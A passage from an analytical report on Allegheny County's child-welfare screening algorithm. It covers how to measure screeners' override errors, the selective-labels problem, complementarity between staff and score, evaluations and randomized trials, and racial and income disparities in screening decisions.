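| Acceptance for services | The investigator and a supervisor | During or after the investigation | Requires an investigation |
| Substantiation | The investigator | At the end of the investigation | Requires an investigation |
| Re-referral | Anyone who calls the hotline | Studies count from 60 days to two years | An investigation may solve the problem, or make others watch the family more closely |
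| Foster placement | A court, in a case the county brings | Studies count from three months to two years | An investigation can lead to removal, or to help that prevents it |
| Hospital treatment for injury | Whoever brings the child in, and the doctors | At any time | An investigation may prevent the injury |

Under the first version of the tool, the county accepted about 39 percent of newly investigated GPS referrals for services. Investigators don't see the score, but they work for the same agency as the screeners and may share their ideas about which families need help. Acceptance shows that a colleague with more information agreed with the decision to investigate. It was also the main evidence that staff had good reason to investigate families whose scores were too low because of the scoring fault.

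Allegheny County couldn't build its model to predict substantiation, an official finding that maltreatment occurred, although that seems like a better measure. This is because Pennsylvania has no very meaningful definition of substantiation for GPS reports, the only ones that screeners can close. *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, by Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein, describes a New Zealand model that does predict such findings for newborns.

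Re-referral can be checked for every family, whatever staff decided. The county also calls it independent of the child-welfare system because the reports come from the community. But a second call may be about a custody dispute, and a family that nobody reports again may have moved away or become more isolated.

The 2019 impact evaluation that Allegheny County DHS published counts a screen-in as accurate if the investigation led to further action or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. It counts a screen-out as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time. If an investigator finds nothing wrong and an angry neighbor calls again a month later, that call makes the screen-in count as accurate, though it would have made a screen-out of the same referral count as a mistake.

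### One hundred flagged referrals

Acceptance for services has a problem that statisticians call selective labels. Researchers know what an investigation would find only for the referrals that staff investigated, and those referrals are not a random sample.

At the rate De-Arteaga and colleagues found, staff would investigate 66 of 100 referrals that display a mandatory flag and screen out the other 34. Suppose the county accepts 33 of the 66 for services, and an override counts as a mistake if an investigation would have led to acceptance.

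| | 66 investigated | 34 screened out |
|---|---|---|
| Did the family need services? | Yes for 33, no for 33 | Unknown |
| Did a re-referral or removal follow? | Known | Known |
| What would the other decision have led to? | Unknown | Unknown |

None, some or all of the 34 closed families might have needed services, so the share of overrides that were mistakes could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. The 66 completed investigations don't narrow that range unless we assume something about how the investigated families compare with the closed ones.

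One could assume that staff choose no worse than chance, so that closed families need services no more often than investigated ones. Half of the investigated families needed services, so under this assumption at most 17 of the 34 overrides were mistakes. This halves the range, but it assumes that screeners aren't closing the wrong referrals, which is part of what the study should test.

Later events can raise the lower end of the range. Suppose courts remove children from 3 of the 34 families within two years. If investigators would have accepted those three families at the time of the first call, at least 9 percent of the overrides were mistakes. But a parent may have relapsed a year after the call, so closing the referral could have been right at the time. Even if we accept both assumptions, the range runs from 9 to 50 percent, so the screeners could be excellent or no better than picking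 families at random.

Re-referral can be checked for all 34 overrides, but it is an odd measure of whether they were right. Allegheny County DHS reports that before the tool, nine in ten of the highest-scoring children whom staff screened out were referred again within two years. At that rate, about 31 of the 34 overrides would count as mistakes. But among all GPS referrals in the county's 2010–2014 data, 45 percent of investigated children also had another referral within two years, compared with 53 percent of screened-out children. Many of the 31 families would probably have been referred again whatever staff had decided.

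### Foster placement as a measure of danger

The score now predicts only court-ordered removal, and Rittenhouse and colleagues also use later removals to decide which screening decisions were errors. If removal is a poor measure of danger, an override counted as an error may only be a case where the screener disagreed with a court.

Critics object that removing a child is an action by the authorities, which is different from maltreatment itself. In *The Devil is in the Details*, the ACLU's audit of the tool, the auditors ask how anyone can measure its errors when it predicts "future agency actions". They also describe a feedback loop in which the tool influences the removals that researchers later use to judge it.

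The county replies that placement is "reasonably independent" of its child-welfare system because a judge decides on each placement and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers. This is a fair answer to the charge that caseworkers produce the outcome themselves, since a judge can refuse a removal that the county wants. But a judge can't order a removal for a family the county never brings to court, so court review doesn't correct for the children the county missed.

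No score influenced the removals used to train the second version, which weakens the feedback-loop objection to it. Vaithianathan and colleagues used referrals from April 2010 to July 2014 and followed the children until July 31, 2016, just before the launch. The loop could still affect any model trained on later data, and any study that judges the tool by removals since 2016. It can also affect later scores through the model's inputs, because an investigation prompted by one score is part of the family's record when the next call comes.

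Bias in the removals is harder to dismiss. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research in Michigan by Baron and colleagues (2026), who found that calls about Black children led to foster care more often than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. A model that accurately predicts biased removals will reproduce the bias, and a screener who corrects for it will look inaccurate when judged against those removals.

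#### When an investigation prevents a removal

Even perfectly fair courts would leave another problem. A screener needs to know how much an investigation would help:

benefit = P(harm if closed) − P(harm if investigated)

The score instead estimates P(removal if investigated). Two invented families show how far apart these can be.

| | Harm if closed | Harm if investigated | Benefit | Removal if investigated |
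|---|---|---|---|---|
| First family | 30% | 25% | 5 points | 40% |
| Second family | 30% | 5% | 25 points | 3% |

The second mother will accept drug treatment as soon as someone offers it, so a visit would help her children far more than it would help the first family's. But the first family's risk score is much higher. If staff investigate the second family and the treatment works, the children are not removed, and the investigation looks needless.

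About 39 percent of investigated referrals led to services, but only about 9 percent led to a child's removal within 90 days. So in at least 30 of every 100 investigations, the county thought the family needed services but did not remove a child in that time. Researchers who measure errors by removals within 90 days would count all of these investigations as false alarms.

In 2017, the tool's designers accepted that if investigations prevent removals, investigated children should be removed less often than screened-out children. But they thought that a substantial share of removals might be inevitable, in which case good screeners would investigate those families, and few removals would occur among the families they screened out. In the designers' data, courts placed 13 percent of investigated children and 5 percent of screened-out children outside their homes within two years. These rates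 don't show whether screeners picked out the children in most danger or whether an investigation itself makes removal more likely, as one screener told Kawakami and colleagues.

Comparing the tool with screeners on the outcomes it was built to predict also favors the tool. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that the score predicted those outcomes better than workers' decisions did, but that the workers were trying to achieve something else. If a screener judged only whether the children were safe that week, a removal 18 months later doesn't show whether the screener was right. Immediate safety is even harder to find in the records than long-run risk.

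### The check against hospital records

If the score predicted only what courts and agencies do, it should have little connection with the injuries doctors treat. To test this, the designers linked county referrals to the records of UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most of the county's children use.

In the first version of this check, about a quarter of 64,371 referred children had visited the hospital. Of the children whose highest placement score was 20, 3.14 percent had visited after a physical assault, compared with 0.18 percent of those who scored 1, a ratio of 17. For accidental falls, the figures were 5.25 and 3.79 percent, a ratio of 1.4. The gap between the two ratios is decent evidence that the score reflects real danger, because they should have been closer if high-scoring families simply went to the hospital more often.

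But these figures don't show whether a child's score came before the hospital visit. The researchers used the highest score each child had ever received and counted hospital visits both before and after the referral. If a hospital treats a beaten child and reports the family, that report becomes part of the record used to calculate later scores, so the injury helps produce the score.

The same flaw affects their test on fatal and near-fatal abuse, which counts any child ever involved in such an incident, including some first reported after it. In that test, when a child's predicted chance of placement was ten percentage points higher, the chance of an incident was 0.05 percentage points higher. That is a large difference relative to the average of 0.1 percent, but some of it may exist because the incident raised the child's predicted chance of placement.

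Higher scores are still linked to injury when the score comes before the injury. Placement scores averaged 15.0 in the two years before a visit for assault, compared with 12.0 before a visit for an accidental fall. For the tool's second version, the designers paired scores with injuries in four ways, two of which counted only injuries after the referral, and found that injuries rose with the score.

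#### How strong the link is

*Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020) covers 47,305 children and compares the highest-scoring 5 percent with the lowest-scoring half.

| Hospital visits per 100 children | Top 5% of scores | Bottom 50% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
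| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The tenfold difference in abuse injuries comes from comparing only the two ends of the risk scale. The 2019 methodology report's much smaller figure, 1.46 times the odds, comes from comparing high-risk children with everyone else. If 1 percent of the other children had such an injury, about 1.5 percent of the high-risk children would. Other differences between the studies may also contribute to the gap.

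The smaller figure is more relevant to overrides because a supervisor who lifts the high-risk default is deciding about a family already above the cut-off, often with a score of 18, not choosing between the top 5 percent and the bottom half. Even in the top 5 percent, about 98 of every 100 children had no recorded abuse injury. A screener could close many of those referrals without any of the children going to the hospital with such an injury, and this would show very little about the screener's skill.

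The link between high risk scores and later abuse injuries was weaker for Black children. In the 2019 report, high-risk children who weren't Black had 1.60 times the odds of such an injury, while for Black children the ratio was 1.23. The designers conclude that the score is especially sensitive to the risks facing white children, and that the system may be protecting white children too little. Black families' scores may instead reflect more contact with public agencies and less actual danger, which would also weaken the link with injury. The hospital data fit both explanations, which lead to opposite advice about overriding a Black family's high score.

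Doctors' records aren't neutral either. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that doctors are more likely to report possible abuse when a child is Black and to miss it when a child is white. If doctors diagnose abuse with the same bias, a count of injuries diagnosed as abuse will contain some of the bias that the check is meant to avoid. Counting all injuries reduces this problem but also includes ordinary accidents.

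The largest gap in the hospital check is neglect, the subject of most General Protective Services (GPS) reports. An eight-year-old who comes to school hungry and dirty may badly need help and never go to an emergency room. The hospital check rebuts the claim that the score predicts only official behavior, but it can't show that removal is a good measure of neglect.

It also can't show whether particular overrides were right, because staff may have screened out exactly those flagged referrals where the children were safe. To find out, researchers would have to compare injury rates between the flagged children whom staff screened out and those whom staff investigated. Hospital records cover both groups, so this is possible, but a low injury rate among investigated children could mean either that staff investigated the wrong families or that the investigations worked.

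### What statistics can recover

Bounds require almost no assumptions, so they leave a wide range of possible answers. Other methods narrow that range by adding assumptions, some of which are implausible for a hotline.

#### Estimating the decision that staff didn't make

Counterfactual risk models, which Coston and colleagues (2020) proposed for this kind of decision, estimate what would have happened to every family under one chosen decision. One way of doing this gives extra weight to the families that received it:

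estimated rate if all closed = (1/n) × sum over closed families of [outcome ÷ P(closed | X)]

Suppose 100 families have nearly identical records and staff close the referrals of 20. The method counts each of those 20 families as five. If a child in 2 of them later suffers a serious injury, the method estimates that a child in 10 of the 100 families would have been seriously injured if staff had closed every referral.

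This works if X contains everything that affected both the decision and the outcome, and if every kind of family had some chance of each decision. The second condition is reasonable for flagged referrals, since staff close a good share of them. The first fails if screeners have useful information that X leaves out. For example, staff may have closed those 20 referrals because callers mentioned a sober grandmother in the home. In that case the other 80 families were in more danger, and the estimate of 10 is too low. A researcher who used this method on overrides would have to assume that screeners know nothing useful beyond the records, which is the very thing the research was meant to test.

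The AFST depends on a similar assumption, because its model was fitted to investigated families but is used to score all referred families, including those whose referrals staff would have closed for unrecorded reasons.

#### Correcting a faulty stand-in

Guerdan and colleagues (2023) deal with the stand-in and the screening decision together. Their approach separates the outcome people care about from the one in the records, and allows the error rates to depend on the decision. For removal, the relation is:

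removal rate = m × (1 − missed) + (1 − m) × wrongly removed

In this equation, m is the share of children who are maltreated, "missed" is the share of maltreated children whom courts don't remove, and "wrongly removed" is the share of non-maltreated children whom courts remove. The table applies the equation to the removal rates from the county's 2010–2014 data, using invented error rates.

| | Investigated | Screened out |
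|---|---|---|
| Removed within two years (real) | 13% | 5% |
| Missed (invented) | 50% | 80% |
| Wrongly removed (invented) | 3% | 1% |
| Implied share maltreated | 21% | 21% |

With these error rates, screeners picked families no better than chance, although the removal rates make them look fairly good. Courts could plausibly miss more maltreated children among families nobody investigated. If the error rates were the same in both groups, the screeners would look good again. The method identifies which facts are missing, but it can't be used to find the real error rates, which would require knowing which children were maltreated.

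#### Comparing lenient and strict screeners

Some screeners close more referrals than others. Suppose a lenient screener and a strict one each receive 100 similar referrals. The lenient screener investigates 40, and the county accepts 16 of those for services. The strict screener investigates 50, and the county accepts 18. The ten extra investigations lead to two more acceptances, so about 20 percent of the referrals that only the lenient screener would close need services.

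This comparison works only if referrals reach screeners roughly at random and the strict screener would investigate every family the lenient one would, plus some more. Allegheny County has the necessary variation, since senior screeners investigated more often than juniors. But supervisors sometimes gave the seniors more complex cases, and supervisors also make the final decision. The second condition fails if screeners also differ in what they notice, because a perceptive screener may investigate a family whose referral a stricter colleague would close. The comparison also provides no information about families whose referrals every screener would close.

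Rittenhouse and colleagues use a recent method that Baron and colleagues developed for Michigan. It estimates how differently staff treat groups of children who have the same potential for future maltreatment. The method doesn't require knowing which decisions were right, but its results are group averages, so they can't show which of the 34 overrides were mistakes.

#### Randomizing

Randomization could remove the selection problem, depending on what is randomized. Allegheny County chose not to run a randomized trial, mainly for practical reasons. In another child-protection system, Grimon and Mills (2022) gave workers access to a risk score at random and counted the children's hospital visits for injury. Hospital records exist whether or not staff investigate, so this measure avoids the selective-labels problem. But such a trial tests whether showing a score helps on average, not whether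 a worker was right to reject a particular score.

To test overrides, the county would have to follow up at random on referrals that staff decide to close. It couldn't ethically close referrals at random when screeners believe the children are in danger, but it could send someone to visit a random sample of the families it was about to screen out. If visitors found a need for services in 2 of 10 families, the true share of mistakes could be from about 3 to 56 percent. If they found a need in 40 of 200, the range would narrow to about 15 to 26 percent. The county could reach 200 visits in about two years by checking half of its overrides, assuming the override rate in the example and as many flags as staff saw in 2016 and 2017.

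The county could audit screening decisions by extending the hotline's existing field screens, which are home visits, to a random sample of flagged families with children of any age. When the AFST launched, the county lowered the age limit for compulsory visits from six to three. The 2019 evaluation found slightly more repeat referrals for screened-out children aged four to six after the change, which may mean that the visits had identified families whose cases staff would otherwise have closed. The audit's results would still depend on the visitor's judgment, and the county would have to hide the score from the visitor and accept that some families would receive visits that screeners thought unnecessary.

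## Whether screener and score together outperform either alone

Random visits to families whose referrals staff had closed would show how often an override was a mistake, but not whether a county makes better decisions with both a screener and a score than with either alone. A screener can know things the score leaves out and still make decisions worse by acting on them too often. Researchers use "complementarity" for both the extra knowledge and the better decisions, so the two need separate definitions.

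### Weak and strict complementarity

Let X stand for the model's inputs, D for the screener's choice (1 to investigate, 0 to close) and Y for the outcome (1 if the child is in danger). Complementarity in the weak sense means that the screener's choice still predicts the outcome among referrals with the same inputs:

P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) > P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0)

The software can't distinguish between referrals with identical data, and neither can a person who only interprets that data better. If the families a screener investigates are consistently in more danger than families with the same data whose referrals she closes, she has information that the software lacks.

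Complementarity in the strict sense means that the screener and the score together make better decisions than either would alone:

L(screener with score) < L(screener alone)

L(screener with score) < L(score alone)

L is the average harm from mistakes. To calculate it, someone has to decide how much worse it is to miss a child in danger than to investigate a family needlessly.

In the invented example below, 100 families have the same high-risk inputs and 100 have the same low-risk inputs. If the county relied on the score alone, it would investigate all the high-risk families and none of the low-risk ones.

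| | High-risk families | Low-risk families |
|---|---|---|
| Screener investigates | 60, with 52 in danger (87%) | 20, with 4 in danger (20%) |
| Screener closes | 40, with 28 in danger (70%) | 80, with 6 in danger (8%) |
| Mistakes by screener with score | 36 | 22 |
| Mistakes by score alone | 20 | 10 |

The weak definition holds for both kinds of family, since in each the families the screener investigates are in more danger than those she doesn't. But she makes 58 mistakes, and following the score alone would result in only 30. If she made 70 before she had the score, the county could truthfully report that the tool had improved her decisions, even though it would make fewer mistakes by using the score alone.

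When the screener overrides high scores, she picks out the safer families, but 70 percent of them are still in danger. Her information would be more useful if missing a child counted ten times as much as a needless investigation. Her weighted errors on the low-risk families would then total 76, compared with 100 if all those cases were closed. She would still do worse overall than the score alone because of the high-risk families whose cases she closed.

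### A test using matched pairs

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur et al., 2023) introduces a test for weak complementarity. A researcher pairs cases with identical or nearly identical inputs and measures how well the expert's decisions fit the outcomes. The researcher then flips a coin for each pair and swaps the two decisions if it lands heads.

If the expert knows nothing beyond the inputs, swapping the two cases' decisions shouldn't matter, because each decision could just as easily have gone to the other case. The researcher repeats the random swaps many times and counts how often the shuffled decisions fit the outcomes at least as well as the real ones. If this almost never happens, the expert probably has information that the model lacks.

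Only pairs in which both the decisions and the outcomes differ affect the result. For example, a hotline might have 40 such pairs, and in 28 of them staff had chosen to investigate the child who later came to harm. If staff had chosen by coin flip, they would have picked that child in 28 or more pairs less than 1 percent of the time.

Passing the test shows only that the weak definition is met. Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency-room doctors deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors were using information missing from a standard risk score, although the score was arguably more accurate than their decisions.

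To run the test on the AFST, a researcher would need the inputs exactly as the software used them on the day of the call. The tool weights more than 100 variables, so close matches would be rare except among families with very short records. Matching on the score alone would be too crude, because very different families can have the same score. For the years of the scoring fault, the researcher would also have to match the scores that screeners saw, since these might have differed even for two identical families.

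A suitable outcome measure is harder to find. Because of selective labels, it can't be something that only an investigation would reveal, and the decision to investigate must not affect it. Removal from the home fails the second condition because an investigation can lead to removal, so investigated children might have more removals even if staff had chosen them at random.

Hospital injuries have the opposite problem. If a screener sends a case for investigation and this prevents an injury, the records contain no injury to show that the choice was right. A positive result based on injuries would therefore be convincing, but a negative one could just mean that investigations had prevented injuries. None of the Allegheny County evaluations discussed here uses the matched-pair test.

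### Allegheny County before and after the tool

Most of the evidence compares staff who have a score with staff who don't. For the first version of the AFST, this evidence comes from a Stanford evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, which Allegheny County DHS published in 2019. They compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018.

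As in the previous section, a screen-in counts as accurate if further action or a repeat report followed within 60 days, and a screen-out counts as accurate if no repeat report followed in that time.

| Comparison | Accurate screen-ins | Accurate screen-outs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rates, before and after | 42.9% and 46.6% | 85.0% and 84.3% |
| Change after adjusting for child and household | +2.9 points (1.0 to 4.8) | −1.2 points (−2.5 to 0.1) |
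| Immediate change, allowing for earlier trends | +10.2 points (7.2 to 13.2) | −2.5 points (−5.1 to 0.2) |

Staff with the score were somewhat better at choosing which families to investigate, and may have been slightly worse at choosing which referrals to close. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimate that each month about 24 more children were accurately screened in and about 11 more were inaccurately screened out, though the second figure could be due to chance.

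After the initial jump of 10 points, the accuracy of screen-ins fell by about half a point a month, or about 7 points by March 2018. Accuracy had already been declining before the launch, so the tool's effect may not have faded that quickly. If the earlier decline had continued without the tool, accuracy in March 2018 would have been about 6 points lower than it was with the score.

The gains also differed by age and were largest for children aged 7 to 12, at 4.6 points. The evaluation's summary lists children under four among those with larger or longer-lasting gains, but its adjusted figures show no improvement for them (−0.1 points). There is therefore no evidence on this measure that the score helped staff protect the youngest children, who are the most vulnerable to serious injury.

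Staff turnover probably doesn't explain the overall improvement. Of the 11 screeners who handled many referrals in both periods, 10 made more accurate screen-ins after the launch, even accounting for the kinds of families they dealt with. Most of these individual gains were small enough to be due to chance, but so many screeners would be unlikely to improve if nothing had changed.

The score may not have been the only change. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that screeners had previously gathered information for supervisors, who made the decisions. After the launch, screeners also recommended what to do. The county changed its rules on home visits at the same time. The evaluation therefore compares two ways of running the office, one with the score and one without it.

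The scoring fault was also present throughout the later period, so the evaluation measures what staff achieved with a score that was often wrong. A working tool might have helped them more.

#### The second evaluation

For the later versions of the tool, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared the same earlier period with the 17 months from late October 2019 to March 2021. This time they used CPS referrals, which the score doesn't affect, as a comparison group. If an outcome changed equally for CPS and GPS referrals, the tool probably wasn't the cause.

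The two evaluations also used different definitions of success. In the first, a screen-in counted as accurate if a repeat report followed an investigation that led to no action, because the new report suggested that the screener had been right to worry. In the second, fewer repeat reports counted as an improvement, because they suggested that investigations and services had worked. Both interpretations are reasonable, but a rise in repeat reports could improve the tool's results in the first evaluation and worsen them in the second.

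Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* reports that the share of investigated GPS children for whom the county opened a case fell by 8 percentage points, or 20 percent. The share fell by 18 percent for CPS children, so the county attributes the decline to other policy changes. That is probably right, but it also means that these results show no gain similar to the earlier one in accurate screen-ins. If the tool had still been directing investigations to families who needed services, case openings should have fallen less for GPS referrals than for CPS referrals.

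The results over the following six months were more favorable. Repeat reports fell for investigated GPS children in every risk group except the highest, while they rose for CPS children. Removals after GPS investigations also fell significantly. The drop for CPS children was smaller and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.801).

The pandemic weakens this comparison, even with the CPS group. School closures may have reduced teachers' reports of neglect more than reports of serious abuse, which would lower repeat reports among GPS children whatever tool the county used. The county's summary also reports no direct test of whether the changes in the two groups differ, and a large change for GPS children alongside a small one for CPS children doesn't prove that they do.

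Neither evaluation tests the score alone, so neither can establish that screener and score together outperform either alone. Both suggest that staff with the tool did somewhat better than staff without it, but neither cleanly separates the tool's effect from that of other changes.

### The randomized trial in Colorado

A randomized trial avoids most of these problems because staff with and without the score work in the same office at the same time. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports such a trial, which ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Vaithianathan and her colleagues built the county's tool, and the trial is part of a research program that she and Putnam-Hornstein lead.

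Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. When a family first came up, a computer randomly assigned it to have a score or not, and that assignment applied to any later reports about the family. The tool was similar to Allegheny County's later versions, but it didn't use the current allegation, and no score triggered a default decision. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of cases where they could see one.

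Grimon and Mills measured harm by linking the children to statewide hospital records. They counted six kinds of visits, starting 30 days after a child's family entered the trial.

| Type of visit | Average per child without score | Change with score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
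| Substance use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level on its own. When the researchers combined the six into one index of harm, it was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). They had registered the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, and the weakest was for a simple count of separate visits (p = 0.100).

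These figures come from the February 2026 version of the paper. In the January 2025 version, Grimon and Mills reported a 29 percent fall in injuries, so the estimate has shrunk by more than a quarter. The trial is the best evidence that a score helps hotline staff protect children, but the result is so close to the threshold for statistical significance that another trial could easily contradict it.

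#### How staff used the score

Staff investigated about 30 percent of referrals whether or not they could see a score. They also investigated children with high scores about as often as children with low ones, and seeing the scores hardly changed this. Any reduction in injuries from the score therefore did not come from staff following it.

The teams with the score seem to have chosen better on other grounds. The computer had assigned families at random, so children in the two groups should have faced the same risks initially. Among children whose referrals staff closed, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen the score. This suggests that those teams were better at recognizing which children were safe, although the difference narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5 percent level. Investigators, who didn't consult the score, also found injuries on 11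 percent of the children these teams sent them, compared with 6 percent of those sent by teams without the score.

Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the notes that teams wrote during their discussions. With the score available, the notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to include words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (p = 0.039). The researchers think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, which left them more attention for recent changes. The benefits occurred almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes, which is consistent with this explanation.

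The notes are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers chose the words to fit their ideas about how the tool might work, and some of those words also describe what the score is based on. A team that sees a 19 and writes "prior referrals" may be discussing the score's inputs rather than something the score leaves out. The screen also listed a score for every child, which alone could prompt a mention of siblings.

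The size of the effect is surprising given the transcripts from Douglas County, where staff also didn't follow the score mechanically and it changed the decision on only two of 207 reports. So few changed decisions could hardly prevent a fifth of injury admissions. Either the score changed many more decisions in this county than in Douglas County, perhaps without staff noticing, or the true effect is smaller than the estimate.

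#### What happened when staff rejected a high score

The trial also provides unusually direct evidence about decisions to override high scores. When staff closed the referral of a child who scored 20 without seeing the score, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average for the group whose scores staff did not see. When staff saw the score of 20 and closed the referral anyway, harm was only about 0.1 standard deviations above that average. The difference is large, but it is based on few children and could be due to chance (p = 0.070).

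If the result is real, staff who rejected a very high score were mostly right that the child was not in unusual danger, and the score improved their judgment even when they decided against it. A rule forcing them to investigate these families would then have prevented little further harm. The result doesn't establish weak complementarity, because children with the same score can have different inputs, but it comes closer to showing that overrides are sound than any evidence from Allegheny County.

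#### A second trial

Staff did act on the score in another randomized trial, which Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo describe in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which investigations need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who had the score arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer children had later maltreatment reports.

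That decision comes after the hotline decision, when an investigation is under way, so supervisors may have had less reason to disregard the score. Like the Colorado trial, the study compares people who have a score with people who don't.

### The score alone

To test for strict complementarity, researchers must also compare screener and score together with the score alone. No hotline has screened calls by score alone, so researchers have to simulate it by working out which families would have been investigated if every decision had followed a cut-off on the score.

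In the 2022 paper that also examined racial disparities, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared the decisions Allegheny County staff made with the score to the decisions that would have followed from the score alone. The score alone was more accurate on the outcomes it was built to predict. Taken at face value, this means that strict complementarity, in which staff and score together outperform either alone, fails in Allegheny County, even if staff know things that the score leaves out.

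But those outcomes are an unfair test of staff who are judging immediate safety, and selective labels distort the comparison further. The simulation is fair evidence that staff are worse than the score at predicting those outcomes, but it does little to show that children would be safer without the staff.

The county could also object that it never meant the tool to decide alone, since its Department of Human Services describes the AFST as a tool to assist screeners. Grimon and Mills give two examples of what could go wrong if a tool that ignores the current allegation decided alone. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse might get a low score and be screened out, even though state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history might get a high score and be investigated, even if the new complaint doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

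This is a good reason not to replace the staff, but the comparison is still useful. Allegheny County's defaults already base part of the decision on the score, and the case for strengthening or weakening those defaults depends on how often staff improve on the score. A fairer test would compare staff with the score plus a few legal rules, such as always investigating an allegation of sexual abuse. Staff would have to outperform that combination to show that their judgment adds something a simple rule could not.

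#### The Colorado simulation

Grimon and Mills ran their own simulation using hospital visits, which avoids judging staff by removals. They ranked the children whose teams had no score by the score each would have had, then estimated what would have happened to each child if the county had investigated the top 30 percent. This kept the number of investigations the same, which matters because a rule that investigates more families will miss fewer children.

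| What staff did | What the score would have done | Estimate of the child's later harm |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | Investigate | As recorded |
| Closed | Close | As recorded |
| Investigated | Close | As recorded, assuming that closing would have been no worse |
| Closed | Investigate | As recorded, minus an assumed benefit from the investigation |

The third row deliberately favors the score. When staff investigated a child with a score of 4 and the visit prevented a serious injury, the simulation assumes the child would have been just as safe if the referral had been closed based on the score. The score alone therefore can't do worse than staff without a score, so the simulation can't be used to compare those two.

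Nobody knows how much an investigation helps, so the researchers tried a range of values for its benefit when they compared the score alone with staff who had the score. Staff with the score did better for any benefit below one standard deviation, which is about twice the gap in harm between children in foster care and other children. For larger benefits, the two were about equal. Even where staff with the score did better, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

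The researchers' conclusion that people and algorithms together "outperformed either party on its own" is too strong. The trial supports half of the strict definition, because staff did better with the score than without it, though that result is borderline. For the other half, staff with the score at least matched a version of the score that had an unfair advantage. They would therefore be fairly likely to beat a real score-only hotline, but this evidence comes from a simulation and the margin is uncertain.

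None of these studies therefore meets the strict definition, though the Colorado trial comes close. There are reasons to expect a different result in Allegheny County, where a screener works mostly alone, has to guess at the score's inputs and needs a supervisor to override a default, whereas in Colorado a group discussed each referral, knew what went into the score and could ignore it without asking anyone.

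Grimon and Mills also suggest that leaving the current allegation out of the model may have helped by making clear to staff what they were there to contribute. Allegheny County's screeners had that division of labor only under the first version of the tool.

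## Racial, income and disability disparities

About 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but roughly half of the referrals to its hotline involve a Black child. Screeners can widen or narrow the disparity when they choose which of the reported families to investigate. Supporters of discretion argue that overrides narrow it, because screeners can make allowances for a score built from the records of unequal systems.

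Staff using the AFST produced a much smaller racial gap than the score alone would have. It is disputed whether that gap was also smaller than the one before staff had a score.

### Three measures of a gap

The raw gap is the difference between two groups' screen-in rates. The gap at equal score is that difference among families with the same risk score. Unwarranted disparity is the difference among children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

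The table applies all three to an invented hotline with 100 referrals of Black children and 100 of white children.

| Referrals | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 of 100 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 15 points |
| High score | 48 of 60 (80%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 5 points |
| Low score | 12 of 40 (30%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 5 points |
| Child would be maltreated if left at home | 48 of 60 (80%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 10 points |
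| Child would be safe at home | 12 of 40 (30%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 points |

Ten points of the raw 15-point gap are unwarranted. The rest is warranted because more of the Black children in this example are in danger (60 against 50). The gap between children with equal scores is only 5 points, but it understates the unequal treatment because it relies on a score that underestimates the danger to white children. The score rates only 40 white children as high-risk, although 50 are in danger, while it rates 60 Black children as high-risk, which matches the number in danger.

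The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If this hotline investigated every high score and nothing else, the gap at equal scores would fall to zero, but the raw gap would grow to 20 points (60 percent versus 40 percent). A county that followed its tool more closely could therefore truthfully report that its decisions had become more equal by one measure and less equal by the other.

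Real records contain no equivalent of the last two rows, so researchers have to estimate unwarranted disparity using a stand-in for maltreatment.

### Staff compared with the score alone

Two studies compared staff decisions with simulated decisions that followed the score mechanically. Cheng and colleagues simulated investigating every child on a referral scoring 15 or more. Fogliato and colleagues simulated investigating the highest-scoring referrals, up to the number that staff actually investigated.

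| Groups compared | Score alone | Staff with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white children (first study) | 71% and 51%, a gap of 20 points | 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points |
| Referrals with and without a Black child (second study) | 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points | 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points |
| Poorer and other neighborhoods (second study) | 65% and 54%, a gap of 11 points | 58% and 57%, a gap of 1 point |

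The 20-point figure depends partly on the cut-off. Cheng and colleagues tried cut-offs from 10 to 20, and 15 produced the second-largest gap, though all of them produced a larger gap than staff did. They chose 15 because the software's "high" band starts there and because it leads to roughly as many investigations as staff made.

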